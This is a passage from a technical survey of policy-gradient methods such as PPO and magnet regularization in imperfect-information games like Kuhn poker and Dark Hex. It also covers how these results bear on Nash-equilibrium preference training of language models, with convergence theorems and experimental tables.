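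| Entropy coefficient | Random opponents | Greedy opponents | "Smart" rule-based opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4% | 58.2% | 37.1% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| 0.10 | 87.0% | 60.3% | 39.7% |

Without a bonus, the policy became nearly deterministic, often giving its most likely action a probability above 90%, even for the opening play. Patwa suggests that this made the policy settle too early on poor actions and become predictable.

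The Big 2 result provides little evidence about equilibrium, though. With four players, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a fixed payoff, and Patwa didn't measure exploitability. The test opponents followed fixed rules and couldn't have exploited a predictable player, so the gain against them probably came from better exploration during training. Each result also comes from a single training run. With 1,000 games, the difference between 43.5% and 39.7% is less than two standard errors, even before counting variation between runs.

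Patwa also compared kinds of self-play. PPO won 43.5% of games against the rule-based program when it had trained against only its current policy, and 40.6% when some opponents came from earlier in the run. Training against old opponents, which is the basis of fictitious play, seems mainly to have taken up training time here.

### How far PPO still is from equilibrium

PPO did as well as or better than the other deep learning methods in these tests, but it didn't reach equilibrium in the games that require mixing.

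Rudolph and colleagues also ran classical algorithms that store a separate entry for every information state. The table compares the exploitability these algorithms reached after 512 iterations with Fan and Farina's best PPO results. Discounted CFR is a faster variant of CFR that gives older regrets progressively less weight.

| Method | Abrupt Dark Hex | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
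| Fictitious play, tables | 0.193 | 0.287 |
| PPO, neural network | 0.110 | 0.105 |
| CFR, tables | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| Discounted CFR, tables | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |

Discounted CFR got more than a hundred times closer to equilibrium than PPO in Abrupt Dark Hex, and nearly 300 times closer in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. The formula in Rudolph and colleagues' appendix leaves out the division by two in the usual definition, so the figures for the table-based methods may be twice what that definition would give. An opponent who knew the policy perfectly would win about 55.5% of Abrupt Dark Hex games against PPO and about 50.05% against discounted CFR.

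The table-based methods had a big advantage because they went through the entire game at every iteration, while PPO learned only from the games it played. CFR's better score shows how much PPO could still have improved. But the table-based methods need a game that fits in memory, and deep learning is meant for games that don't, so this result doesn't make CFR an alternative to PPO in a game like Stratego.

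Some of PPO's remaining exploitability must come from the entropy bonus, which shifts the equilibrium the players aim for. Some probably comes from noise, from situations the network rarely or never saw, and perhaps from circling. The experiments can't separate these causes. Rudolph and colleagues scored each run's own policies but didn't average PPO's policies over the run, so nobody knows whether the average would have been less exploitable than the last policy. The learning rate also fell steadily toward zero, which makes any policy settle by the end, whether or not it is near an equilibrium.

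Direct matches are a poor substitute for this measurement. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered only the four board games, the policy gradient methods generally won more from PSRO than a nearly exact equilibrium policy did. An equilibrium policy is hard to beat, but it doesn't necessarily win as much as possible from a weak opponent.

### Whether small games are good tests

Most earlier papers that measured exploitability exactly used Leduc poker or games of similar size. The largest game Rudolph and colleagues list from this work, Liar's Dice with one six-sided die per player, has 24,576 information states. They consider such games bad tests of deep learning because success in them means finding very precise probabilities for a few situations that keep recurring. In a large game, a player has to act sensibly in a vast number of situations that never came up in training, and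 it can be strong without being numerically close to equilibrium.

A run of ten million decisions averages more than 800,000 for each of the twelve information states in Kuhn poker. In Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a run of the same length can reach at most 43% of the information states. The network has to guess how to play in the rest from similar positions, which it doesn't need to do in Kuhn poker.

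Rankings can also change with game size, as they did when the *NashPG* experiments put PPO's update rule into R-NaD. Someone who chose between the two rules by testing them on Kuhn and Leduc poker could have picked the wrong one for larger games.

Small games are still the better place to find out why a method fails. PPO sees every card during training in Kuhn poker, so if it ends up far from equilibrium, the cause must be the update rule, the settings, the noise or the network. A researcher can replace each of these with an exact version and see what changes. Researchers can't trace an exploitability of 0.11 in Abrupt Dark Hex to its cause this way.

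The score is 11% of the largest possible win, which isn't obviously good either. In Kuhn poker, two players who never mix can score as low as 1/6 of a chip, or about 8% of the largest possible win. The comparison is loose because the games are so different, but it is a reason not to treat a middling score in a large game as evidence that the learner has solved the problem of mixing.

The new games are also large only compared with those in earlier tests. Results on a 3×3 board may not carry over to no-limit poker, and the objection to Leduc could one day apply to these games too.

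### What changes for the Kuhn poker result

The 2024 argument about language models relied on a figure in which PPO and SAC did badly in Kuhn poker. Rudolph and colleagues tested neither Kuhn poker nor SAC, so they haven't refuted that figure, but they have weakened the conclusions people can draw from it.

The entropy coefficient behind the figure was not reported. If the experiment used a library default, that value was well below the range that worked in all the later tests, and the result would reflect the default more than PPO. PPO's poor result in a toy game also no longer supports the conclusion that hidden-information games need a specialised method, because the specialised deep methods mostly did worse than PPO in games with a million times as many information states.

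The new results don't contradict the theorems on cycling, because those theorems don't include an entropy bonus. PPO has this bonus, which counteracts cycling, but most people had set it too low.

The remedy should cause only a small loss in Kuhn poker, even though the whole task there is to play precisely. With a temperature of 0.1 chips, the earlier calculation for the Jack and the Queen put the loss from the bonus at 0.006 chips per hand. An easy test would be to repeat the Kuhn experiment with a range of entropy coefficients. If exploitability dropped to around a hundredth of a chip, the original failure was due to tuning. If it stayed high at every coefficient, the bonus couldn't be the cause, and there would be a much stronger case that PPO itself has difficulty converging to a mixed strategy.

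There is no comparable evidence for SAC. It has its own entropy setting, but it also learns from a buffer of games against outdated opponents, and tuning PPO can't show whether that matters.

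## 2024–2026: Convergence proofs for policy gradient and changes to PPO

When Rudolph and colleagues found that PPO could match the specialised deep methods, no theorem explained why its latest policy should approach equilibrium. The guarantee for magnetic mirror descent (MMD) covers policies in sequence form, but a network outputs action probabilities at one information state at a time. Two theoretical papers, one from 2024 and one from later in 2025, narrowed that gap. Several other papers changed PPO to reduce the exploitability that remains at the end of training.

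### Feedback that a sampled hand can supply

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) weights the action values at an information state $s$ by $w(s)$, the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead there. This weight is awkward for a program that learns from sampled hands, because how often it reaches $s$ also depends on its own choices. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker checks the Queen only 5% of the time. The decision whether to call after that check then comes up a twentieth as often as it would under CFR's weighting, so a sampled version of CFR has to multiply each result by 20. These multipliers can get huge. One version of CFR avoids them by exploring a large part of the game at every iteration, but in Stratego that means visiting more than $10^{200}$ information states, compared with at most 4,000 in one sampled game.

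In 2024, Liu and colleagues removed the correction. If $m(s)$ is the probability that the player's own choices lead to $s$, the two kinds of feedback are

$$\text{CFR: } w(s)\,q(s,a),\qquad \text{new method: } m(s)\,w(s)\,q(s,a).$$

The new method is called Q-function based regret minimization (QFR). A sampled hand reaches $s$ with probability $m(s)\,w(s)$, so the program has to divide the result by the probability of the action it took at $s$, but not by the probabilities of its earlier actions. Ordinary policy gradient methods weight information states in the same way, because a state affects the gradient in proportion to how often play reaches it.

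The drawback is that $m(s)$ changes during training. If the first player starts checking the Queen more often, the feedback for the later calling decision grows, even if the value of calling stays the same. Liu and colleagues therefore make earlier decisions learn more slowly than later ones, so that the scale of the feedback changes slowly. They also give every action a minimum probability, and weight the penalty at each information state by how often both players reach it, so that they can estimate the penalty from sampled hands too.

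With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, they proved that the distances between the policies and the regularized equilibrium add up to at most about $\sqrt T$ over $T$ updates, with high probability. At least one policy must then be within about $1/\sqrt T$ of the equilibrium. They call this best-iterate convergence, and suggest measuring exploitability regularly to find such a policy. The bound also implies that a policy picked at random from the run is close to the regularized equilibrium in expectation, since the average distance shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ too, but the latest policy can still be far from it.

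Liu and colleagues tested tabular QFR on Kuhn and Leduc poker, a small version of Dark Hex, and Liar's Dice, with 100 runs per method. QFR beat MMD and sampled versions of CFR in all four games. They used the same learning rate at every information state, although the theorem requires QFR to learn more slowly at early decisions, so that requirement may be needed only for the proof.

### A proof for the latest policy

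*Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Kalogiannis and Farina, NeurIPS 2025) proved convergence for the latest policy. The proof had to rule out vanishing gradients at bad policies, a problem unrelated to circling. The gradient can vanish because a player's action probabilities at successive decisions multiply. If the first player never checks the Queen, for example, how often that player calls after checking it has no effect on the payoff, so the gradient for that calling rate is zero however bad the rate is.

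Their solution uses the sequence form, where each player's payoff is linear. Let $x$ be a player's action probabilities, $u=c(x)$ the same policy in sequence form, and $f(x)=H(c(x))$ the penalised loss against the current opponent. The penalty makes $H$ strongly convex with some constant $\mu$, which means that

$$H(u)-H^*\le\frac{1}{2\mu}\lVert\nabla H(u)\rVert^2,$$

where $H^*$ is the lowest possible loss. If converting $u$ back into action probabilities stretches distances by a factor of at most $L$, the chain rule gives

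$$f(x)-f^*\le\frac{L^2}{2\mu}\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2.$$

A small gradient therefore means the policy is close to a best response in the penalised game. But the conversion divides by the probability of reaching each decision, so $L$ is finite only if the player reaches every decision with at least some minimum probability.

Kalogiannis and Farina guarantee this with forced exploration. At the start of each game, each player separately, with probability $\gamma$, picks one of their own information states at random, plays the actions that lead towards it, and then returns to their normal policy. With $\gamma=0.1$ in Kuhn poker, the player's own choices lead to each of their six information states with probability at least 1/60. Every action also has a minimum probability, $p_{\min}$.

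The players take turns to update, which helps even in the $xy$ game. If the update to $y$ uses the new value of $x$ instead of the old one, the outward spiral becomes a closed loop, and any pull towards the centre makes it spiral inward. With a step size of 0.1 and a pull of 0.01, simultaneous updates increase the squared distance from equilibrium by 0.8% per step, while alternating updates reduce it by about 0.2% per step on average. In the proof, one player also learns faster than the other. The fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect trains against a best-responding opponent, much as in exploitability descent.

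Under these conditions, the latest pair of policies is an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium after

$$T=\mathrm{poly}\Bigl(\tfrac1\epsilon,\ \tfrac1{p_{\min}},\ \tfrac1\gamma,\ A,\ 2^{D}\Bigr)$$

updates, where $A$ is the largest number of actions at any decision and $D$ is the depth of the game tree. The number of sampled games per update has a bound of the same form. Liu and colleagues' guarantee isn't polynomial in these quantities. The factor $2^D$ is 32 for Kuhn poker, which has two deals and at most three actions, and about 260,000 for a game of 18 moves. Kalogiannis and Farina call their analysis loose in places and expect better rates, so the theorem is better evidence that these methods converge than of how long they take.

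The theorem covers three update rules. The one closest to PPO is natural policy gradient with an entropy penalty of strength $\tau$, which has the form

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_t(a\mid s)^{1-\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)},$$

followed by a correction that keeps every probability above the minimum. For small steps, this is almost the same as MMD with a uniform magnet, applied at one information state at a time. Sokota and colleagues had tested that form of MMD but had no proof for it.

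PPO with a neural network still differs from the analysed methods in several ways.

| | Methods in the theorem | Typical PPO self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Separate parameters for each information state | One network for all information states |
| Updates | Players alternate, and one learns faster | Both players change at once |
| Exploration | Forced visits and a minimum probability for every action | The policy's own randomness |
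| Gradient | One step per large batch of new games | Several clipped passes over each batch, with a learned critic |

Alternating updates would be easy to add to PPO. Forced exploration gets weak in large games. Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe has about 12 million information states per player, so with $\gamma=0.1$ a player would pick any particular state less than once in 100 million games. The network is the hardest difference to remove, because the proof relies on a one-to-one match between action probabilities and sequence-form policies. In a network, a weight that changes how often the player calls with the Queen may also change how often they bluff with the Jack. Fan and Farina note that no general convergence theorem exists for PPO with neural networks.

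### Averaged network weights as the magnet

A uniform magnet pulls the policy towards every legal action, including terrible ones. In Kuhn poker it makes players fold the King some of the time. *EMAgnet* replaces it with a moving average of the network's own past weights. The method, PPO-EMAg, adds a KL penalty between the magnet's policy and the current one to PPO's usual objective. After each pass over the training data, it updates the magnet's weights $\theta_{\text{mag}}$ from the current weights $\theta$:

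$$\theta_{\text{mag}}\leftarrow(1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{mag}}+\tau\,\theta.$$

If $\tau$ is 0.01, the magnet mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. Once the policy has stopped folding the King, the magnet's probability of folding it gradually falls toward zero too.

The experiments use Kuhn poker, four-card Goofspiel and a biased form of rock-paper-scissors, plus two harder versions of each game. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) describes these harder versions, which its authors designed. The forfeit version adds an action to every decision, and choosing it gives a worse result than any in the normal game. In the control version, a player has to walk across a small grid to the square for the action they want, and forfeits if they don't arrive in time. In control Kuhn, each square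 is four steps away and the player has four moves, so at most 12 of the 625 possible move sequences reach either square.

The baselines were PPO with an entropy bonus on either a linear or a power-law schedule. Each method got 700 trial configurations per game, and the best configuration then ran with 24 seeds. The table shows all the Kuhn results and the other three games where the magnet was significantly less exploitable than the latest policy.

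| Game | PPO, linear schedule | PPO, power-law schedule | PPO-EMAg, latest policy | PPO-EMAg, magnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Forfeit Kuhn | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Control Kuhn | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Forfeit rock-paper-scissors | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Control Goofspiel | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |

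The top row shows the closest thing so far to a rerun of the 2024 Kuhn poker experiment. With a tuned entropy bonus, ordinary PPO reached an exploitability of 0.022 to 0.026, while no pair of deterministic policies can get below 0.167. PPO therefore doesn't have to fail badly in Kuhn poker. But the tuning chose among hundreds of configurations using exact exploitability, which is impossible to compute in the largest games.

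Kuhn poker may also be an easy test of mixing. Most of its decisions have a single right answer, and small errors in the others do little harm. In biased rock-paper-scissors the player makes only one decision, and even the best method still had an exploitability of 0.24.

The magnet is an easily computed substitute for the average policy that older methods had to store or imitate. It averages weights rather than policies, but its mean exploitability was never higher than the latest policy's in any of the nine games. It was no lower in Kuhn poker, very slightly lower in forfeit Kuhn, and more than 60% lower in control Goofspiel. The improvements would be expected if the latest policy were still moving around the equilibrium, but they could also come from averaging out the noise of individual updates.

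### Noise in PPO's advantage estimates

Fan and Farina trace part of PPO's error to how it estimates how good an action was. PPO compares the result of a game with its critic's prediction, but the result also depends on what both players did later, which adds noise to the estimate. With a single learner, this noise tends to fade as the policy settles on one action per state. At equilibrium in a game like poker, the players keep randomizing, so the noise never goes away.

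Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the Jack and bluffs 20% of the time, and the second player holds the Queen and calls a third of the time. A bluff wins one chip two times in three and loses two chips otherwise, so it breaks even on average, while a check loses one chip. A perfect critic given both cards predicts −0.8 before the first player acts, so the true advantage of bluffing is 0.8. But PPO's usual estimate, in its simplest form, is 1.8 when the opponent folds and −1.2 when the opponent calls. A better critic can't remove this variation, because it predicts before the opponent chooses.

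Their alternative, Q-boosting, uses a critic that sees both players' information and learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for every action. The value of a state is the average over the current policy, $V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$, and the advantage estimate is

$$\hat A_t=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)+\sum_{k\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\bigl[r_{t+k}+\gamma V(s_{t+k+1})-Q(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\bigr],$$

where $\gamma$ is now the discount, as in PPO. With an exact critic every bracket is zero, so the estimate for the bluff is 0.8 whether or not the opponent calls. With an imperfect critic, the brackets use the actual results to correct its errors. Fan and Farina proved that at $\lambda=1$ the gradient is unbiased for any critic, and that a sufficiently accurate one gives a smaller error than PPO's usual estimator has even with a perfect critic.

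Q-boosting can't remove the noise caused by the deal. If the second player holds the King instead, the advantage of bluffing is −0.8, and the first player can't tell the two cases apart. Across both cases, Q-boosting reduces the variance of the estimate for a bluff from 1.64 to 0.64.

Variance-reduced policy optimization (VRPO) is PPO with this estimator. Fan and Farina tested it on Abrupt Dark Hex, Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Liar's Dice against MMD, phasic policy gradient and two forms of PPO, one of which also has a critic that receives all the hidden information. They report that VRPO used about 5% more computation and that its exploitability was more than 15% lower than every baseline's in all three games.

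That comparison used a regularization coefficient of 0.1 for every method, which was the best value for VRPO but usually not for the others. Fan and Farina also tried four coefficients for each method, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Game | VRPO at 0.1 | Best baseline at 0.1 | Best baseline at its own best coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.086 | 0.115 | 0.095 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.089 | 0.121 | 0.103 |
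| Liar's Dice | 0.099 | 0.111 | 0.102 |

When each method uses its own best coefficient, VRPO's advantage shrinks to 9%, 14% and 3%, and the 3% is within the noise. The new estimator probably helps, but a good part of the reported improvement comes from the choice of coefficient.

VRPO also did much worse than the baselines when the penalty was weak. At a coefficient of 0.02, its exploitability was between 0.23 and 0.33, compared with 0.13 to 0.21 for the baselines. If a weak penalty hurt PPO mainly by failing to suppress noise, a less noisy estimator should have done better there, so the result fits circling better. Scaling could also explain it, because many PPO implementations divide the advantages by their standard deviation. If VRPO does this, its smaller advantages are magnified, which makes the same coefficient a weaker penalty.

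### Learned models, extra training and new starting points

Three other methods speed up training or continue it during play. Holeček and Lisý's NashDreamer learns a model of the game and trains the policy partly on imagined games. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD) with the model needed about a quarter as many real games to match the final exploitability of R-NaD without it. MMD also learned faster with the model, but ended at about the same exploitability. In Leduc, the default settings made the results worse because the model couldn't track which private cards had been dealt. A learned model can therefore get a policy to a given exploitability sooner, but it doesn't change the update rule that determines where the policy settles.

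Kubicek and colleagues continued to train a finished policy during play, starting from the current position. In Goofspiel, Leduc and a tiny version of Battleship, every form of extra training improved weak policies. But the method designed to be safest slightly increased the exploitability of the strongest policies in Goofspiel and Leduc.

Their tests on matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors help explain the danger. They started from policies with exploitability below 0.02 and, in one version, assumed that the opponent had already moved according to the trained policy. If that policy plays paper slightly too often, the learner gradually stops playing rock, and a real opponent can exploit this by playing scissors. A fixed magnet kept the learner close to its starting policy, while a moving magnet let it drift to an exploitable best response. Moving the magnet removes bias when both players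 keep learning, but against a fixed opponent, nothing else keeps the policy near equilibrium.

Lanier and colleagues start some training games from positions in recorded play, so that the learner doesn't have to reach them through its own exploration. With a fixed amount of computation, this let PPO reach lower exploitability in games that are hard to explore. However, the choice of starting positions can give away hidden information. If the recorded players in Kuhn poker bet only with the King, a second player trained from those positions learns never to call with the Queen. In the real game, that gives a best-responding opponent an extra 1/6 of a chip per hand. Lanier and colleagues reduce this bias by giving the network an input that shows whether each game began normally, and they test only the policy for normal starts.

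### Which causes of failure remain

Convergence proofs now cover regularized policy gradient with a separate set of parameters for each information state, but neural network policies can still circle the equilibrium. In the control version of rock-paper-scissors, PPO-EMAg's policy learned to avoid forfeiting and then kept cycling near the equilibrium. For their largest games, Dou Dizhu and no-limit Texas hold'em, Fan and Farina evaluated a moving average of the weights over the last several thousand updates instead of the latest policy.

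Tuning the entropy bonus fixes most of PPO's failure in Kuhn poker, but the bonus still biases the policy. Fan and Farina found that it caused their hold'em program to put some probability on all-in opening bets, which are far from equilibrium play. They suppressed these bets during evaluation by shifting probability towards the program's most likely actions. A magnet that follows the policy reduces this bias, and in Kuhn poker it roughly halved PPO's exploitability.

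In standard PPO, the probability of a rare action still recovers slowly. Natural policy gradient, which Kalogiannis and Farina's theorem covers, doesn't have this problem. Q-boosting removes the noise from later actions but not from hidden cards, and its critic adds errors. Neither the theorem nor the experiments bound the error from the network itself.

Old data in a replay buffer now looks less harmful. VRPO trains its critic on games from the last 64 iterations, and larger buffers didn't make its results worse. Its critic is given the opponent's decisions and averages over the opponent's current policy, which partly corrects for outdated play. SAC's critic normally treats the opponent as part of the environment, so it can't make that correction. In Holeček and Lisý's experiments with R-NaD, a replay buffer helped in Leduc and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe but not in the larger Goofspiel and Battleship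 games. None of these papers tested SAC, so its poor result in Kuhn poker still has no tested explanation.

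## 2024–2026: What the results imply for training language models on preferences

To do well in hidden-information games, PPO needed a strong entropy bonus, which acts as a magnet. Language-model training usually has a magnet already, because developers penalise the model for moving away from a reference model. Unless this penalty is too weak, it should stop the models in a preference game from circling the equilibrium.

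### The reference model as a magnet

Standard RLHF gives each response a fixed score $r(y)$ and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), with responses in place of poker actions and the reference model as the magnet, picks the next policy by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[P(y\succ\pi_t)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

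MMD and ordinary training use the same penalty toward $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. MMD rewards a response for beating the current model, so the reward for a given response changes as the model learns. In ordinary training, clipping or a low learning rate limits how far each update moves the model, as the last term does in MMD.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, trained language models on this game. Their method, INPO, aims at the update

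$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\alpha}\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}.$$

INPO's update is MMD's formula with the step size defined differently. An MMD step of size $\eta$ equals an INPO step of size $\eta/(1+\eta\alpha)$, so the theory of magnets applies directly to INPO when its updates are exact.

Collecting preferences on new responses during training can turn an ordinary maximisation problem into a game. Identity preference optimization (IPO), for example, learns from pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other until the gap reaches a set size. On a fixed dataset this is ordinary maximisation. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved that when the model writes the pairs itself during training, the average gradient is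 the same as in self-play with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They also proved that training can then come to rest only at the equilibrium of that regularized game.

### How weak is too weak

In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) compared several methods on a game with three responses, A, B and C. People prefer B to A 90% of the time, C to B 90% of the time, and A to C 80% of the time. The only equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Every method started with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%.

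Mirror descent without a magnet moved away from the equilibrium. Repeated rounds of IPO, which amount to the same update, also moved away, as did SPPO, a 2024 method that approximates it. Repeated rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO) jumped between policies that nearly always gave one response, because each new batch of preferences favoured the response that beats the one DPO had just settled on. INPO settled, but away from the equilibrium of the original game.

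The size of INPO's error depends on the penalty. The table gives the exact regularized equilibrium of this game when the starting policy is the reference.

| Penalty strength $\alpha$ | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 64.0% |
| 1 | 18.4% | 47.1% | 34.5% | 63.3% |
| 0.1 | 27.5% | 28.0% | 44.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.01 | 35.6% | 26.9% | 37.5% | 50.5% |
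| No penalty (true equilibrium) | 36.4% | 27.3% | 36.4% | 50.0% |

A penalty of 1 leaves the model almost where it started, while a penalty of 0.01 loses only half a percentage point. But a weak penalty may not stop the circling. Close to the equilibrium and with a step size of 1, exact updates in this game spiral outward if the penalty $\alpha$ is below about 0.022 and inward if it is above that. Halving the step size roughly halves the penalty needed. In this game, a developer who takes moderate steps can avoid circling by giving up one or two percentage points.

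COMAL removes the remaining error by moving the magnet each time a method such as INPO has converged. With $\alpha=0.1$ and exact solutions, the best opponent's win rate falls from 64.0% to 53.0%, then 52.5%, then 50.7% over three rounds. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* uses the same idea, but its code keeps the opponent fixed for a whole round. COMAL's code uses the current model as the opponent, updating it at every iteration, which is closer to what the theorems assume.

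### Methods that keep the reference model

INPO guarantees that the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium to the latest policy is at most $32C^2/(\alpha^2(T+1))$ after $T$ updates. The constant $C$ is 1 if the model's log-probabilities never move too far from those of the reference, and larger otherwise. With $C=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the bound falls below 0.01 after 320,000 updates. Liu and colleagues proved a much faster rate for the same update with a small, fixed step. At $\alpha=0.1$ and the largest step their theorem allows, about 0.2, the divergence at least halves every 70 updates.

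Both results treat the policy as a table of probabilities. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for policies whose probabilities depend on shared parameters, as they do in a neural network. One condition of the proof is that a bad policy never has zero gradient. The paper verifies the proof's conditions for simple kinds of policy. For plain self-play, the proof also requires a sufficiently strong penalty.

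They removed that requirement by adding a second magnet that follows the learner. In their practical version, Nash Prox, this magnet is a moving average of the model's own weights. In one experiment, the pull toward this average was ten times as strong as the pull toward the reference model. The extra pull steadies training without adding bias, because it disappears once the model stops changing and the average catches up. The pull toward the fixed reference remains, so Nash Prox converges to the regularized equilibrium.

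### Methods that aim for the original equilibrium

The other methods are designed to reach a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent, with no allowance for the reference model. COMAL's latest policy converges to such a policy, but its theorem gives no rate. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) uses the extragradient method and converges exponentially fast to the regularized equilibrium. If the developer makes the penalty small enough, EGPO also brings the duality gap of the original game below $\epsilon$ in a number of updates roughly proportional to $1/\epsilon$.

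Two papers use optimistic multiplicative weights. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (NeurIPS 2025), by the INPO researchers, introduces a version called ONPO. Its average policy's duality gap shrinks as $1/T$, and its latest policy converges exponentially fast if the game has only one equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) drops the single-equilibrium condition but requires an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability, and the exponential convergence begins only after an initial phase.

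Their bound on this phase is also far better than the previous one. If there are ten responses and the equilibrium uses each of them 10% of the time, the new bound has a factor of $10^6$ where the older one has $10^{40}$.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) avoids training altogether. For each prompt, its Best-of-Nash method draws $N$ responses from an unchanged model, has a preference model compare every pair, and calculates the exact equilibrium among those responses. It then samples its answer from the equilibrium probabilities. A faster variant replaces the exact calculation with optimistic updates and averages the resulting policies. Averaging adds almost no computation here because each policy is only a list of $N$ numbers.

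The table compares the guarantees. The last column counts the model versions a program must keep from one update to the next, excluding temporary copies.

| Method | Target of the latest policy | Guaranteed speed | Main condition | Versions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Regularized equilibrium | $1/T$ | Log-probabilities stay near the reference's | 2 |
| Nash Prox | Regularized equilibrium | Error of $\epsilon$ after about $1/\epsilon$ to $1/\epsilon^2$ updates | Well-behaved gradients | 3 |
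| EGPO | Regularized, or original with a tiny penalty | Exponential, or about $1/\epsilon$ updates | Step size shrinks with the number of responses | 2 |
| COMAL | Original equilibrium | None given | An equilibrium uses every response | 2 |
| ONPO | Original equilibrium | Exponential | Only one equilibrium | 2 |
| Optimistic weights (Chen) | Original equilibrium | Exponential after an initial phase | An equilibrium uses every response | 2 |
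| Best-of-Nash | Equilibrium among sampled responses | No training | Accurate preferences and good samples | 1 |

### Conditions that language models don't meet

COMAL and the method of Chen and colleagues assume an equilibrium policy that gives some probability to every response the model could produce. Every response must then win exactly half of its comparisons with that policy, because a response that won less often would have zero probability at equilibrium. Even gibberish would have to win half the time, since a language model gives it some tiny probability. The assumption also fails in the ordinary case where one response beats all the others. The methods may still work in these cases, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

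EGPO is limited instead by its step size, which can be at most $1/(\alpha+2N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of possible responses. With three responses, this maximum is about 1/7. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the guaranteed progress per update is practically zero.

The experiments also used step sizes far larger than the theorems allow. ONPO's guarantee for the latest policy requires a step size of at most 1/8, and the experiments used values between 67 and 200. At a step size of 200, one exact update would multiply the odds of a response that wins 60% of the time, relative to one that wins 50%, by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. In practice, training stops long before the network has carried out the full update, so the real step is much smaller than the nominal one. Its size is unknown, so developers can't use the theorems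 to predict whether a run will converge or circle.

Stopping early can also cause problems. In simulations with 10 and 100 responses, Chen and colleagues used ten gradient steps per update for three methods, including ONPO and Magnetic Preference Optimization. None of the three converged, even after an extensive search over settings. The researchers suggest that ten steps were too few, although these methods already took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the others. Their own method, which takes one gradient step at a time, did converge, but they lacked the resources to test it on a language model.

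### Whether preferences form cycles

All of this matters only if preferences form cycles, because otherwise the model has no mixture to learn.

Papers on preference games mostly cite two works from psychology and economics, by Kenneth May (1954) and Amos Tversky (1969), as evidence that human preferences form cycles. Groups of people with different tastes can produce cycles, but there is little evidence on how often this happens when people compare language-model responses.

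Preference models tend to predict human choices better than reward models do, but this is indirect evidence and doesn't show that human preferences contain cycles. Preference models can represent cycles, which reward models can't, but they also process the two texts side by side, and that alone may explain their accuracy by making differences easier to detect.

Zhou and colleagues report a more direct sign of what they call non-transitive behaviour. Their judge was a 2-billion-parameter preference model trained on public data. A model trained with Nash-MD beat the reference model in 73% of comparisons, and one trained with Magnetic Preference Optimization did so in 70–72%. Yet the Magnetic Preference Optimization model won 51–54% of direct comparisons with the Nash-MD model.

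One model can beat another head-to-head yet have a lower win rate against the reference model, even when every response has a fixed score and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly. Suppose the reference model scores 0 on every prompt, model X scores 2 on every prompt, and model Y scores 3 on 70% of prompts and 0 on the rest. X beats the reference 88% of the time and Y beats it only 82% of the time, but Y beats X in 55% of comparisons because it scores slightly higher than X on most prompts. This isn't a cycle, since both models beat the reference.

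The direct comparisons in the COMAL, EGPO and Nash Prox experiments contain no cycles. In each set, the trained models can be ranked so that every model beats all those below it. Preferences between individual responses could still form cycles that disappear when averaged over many prompts. Best-of-Nash can be used to check this with little computation. Its equilibrium is a single response whenever one sample beats all the others, so counting how often the equilibrium mixes several responses would measure how common cycles are, at least for the preference model.

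### Higher win rates without cycles

Most of these methods beat their competitors on benchmarks, but an experiment in the INPO paper suggests that reaching an equilibrium isn't the main reason. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with two kinds of feedback, a preference model and a Bradley–Terry reward model. The reward model's preferences can't form a cycle. The table shows win rates on two benchmarks where GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a reference answer.

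| Feedback | Benchmark | Iterative DPO | INPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
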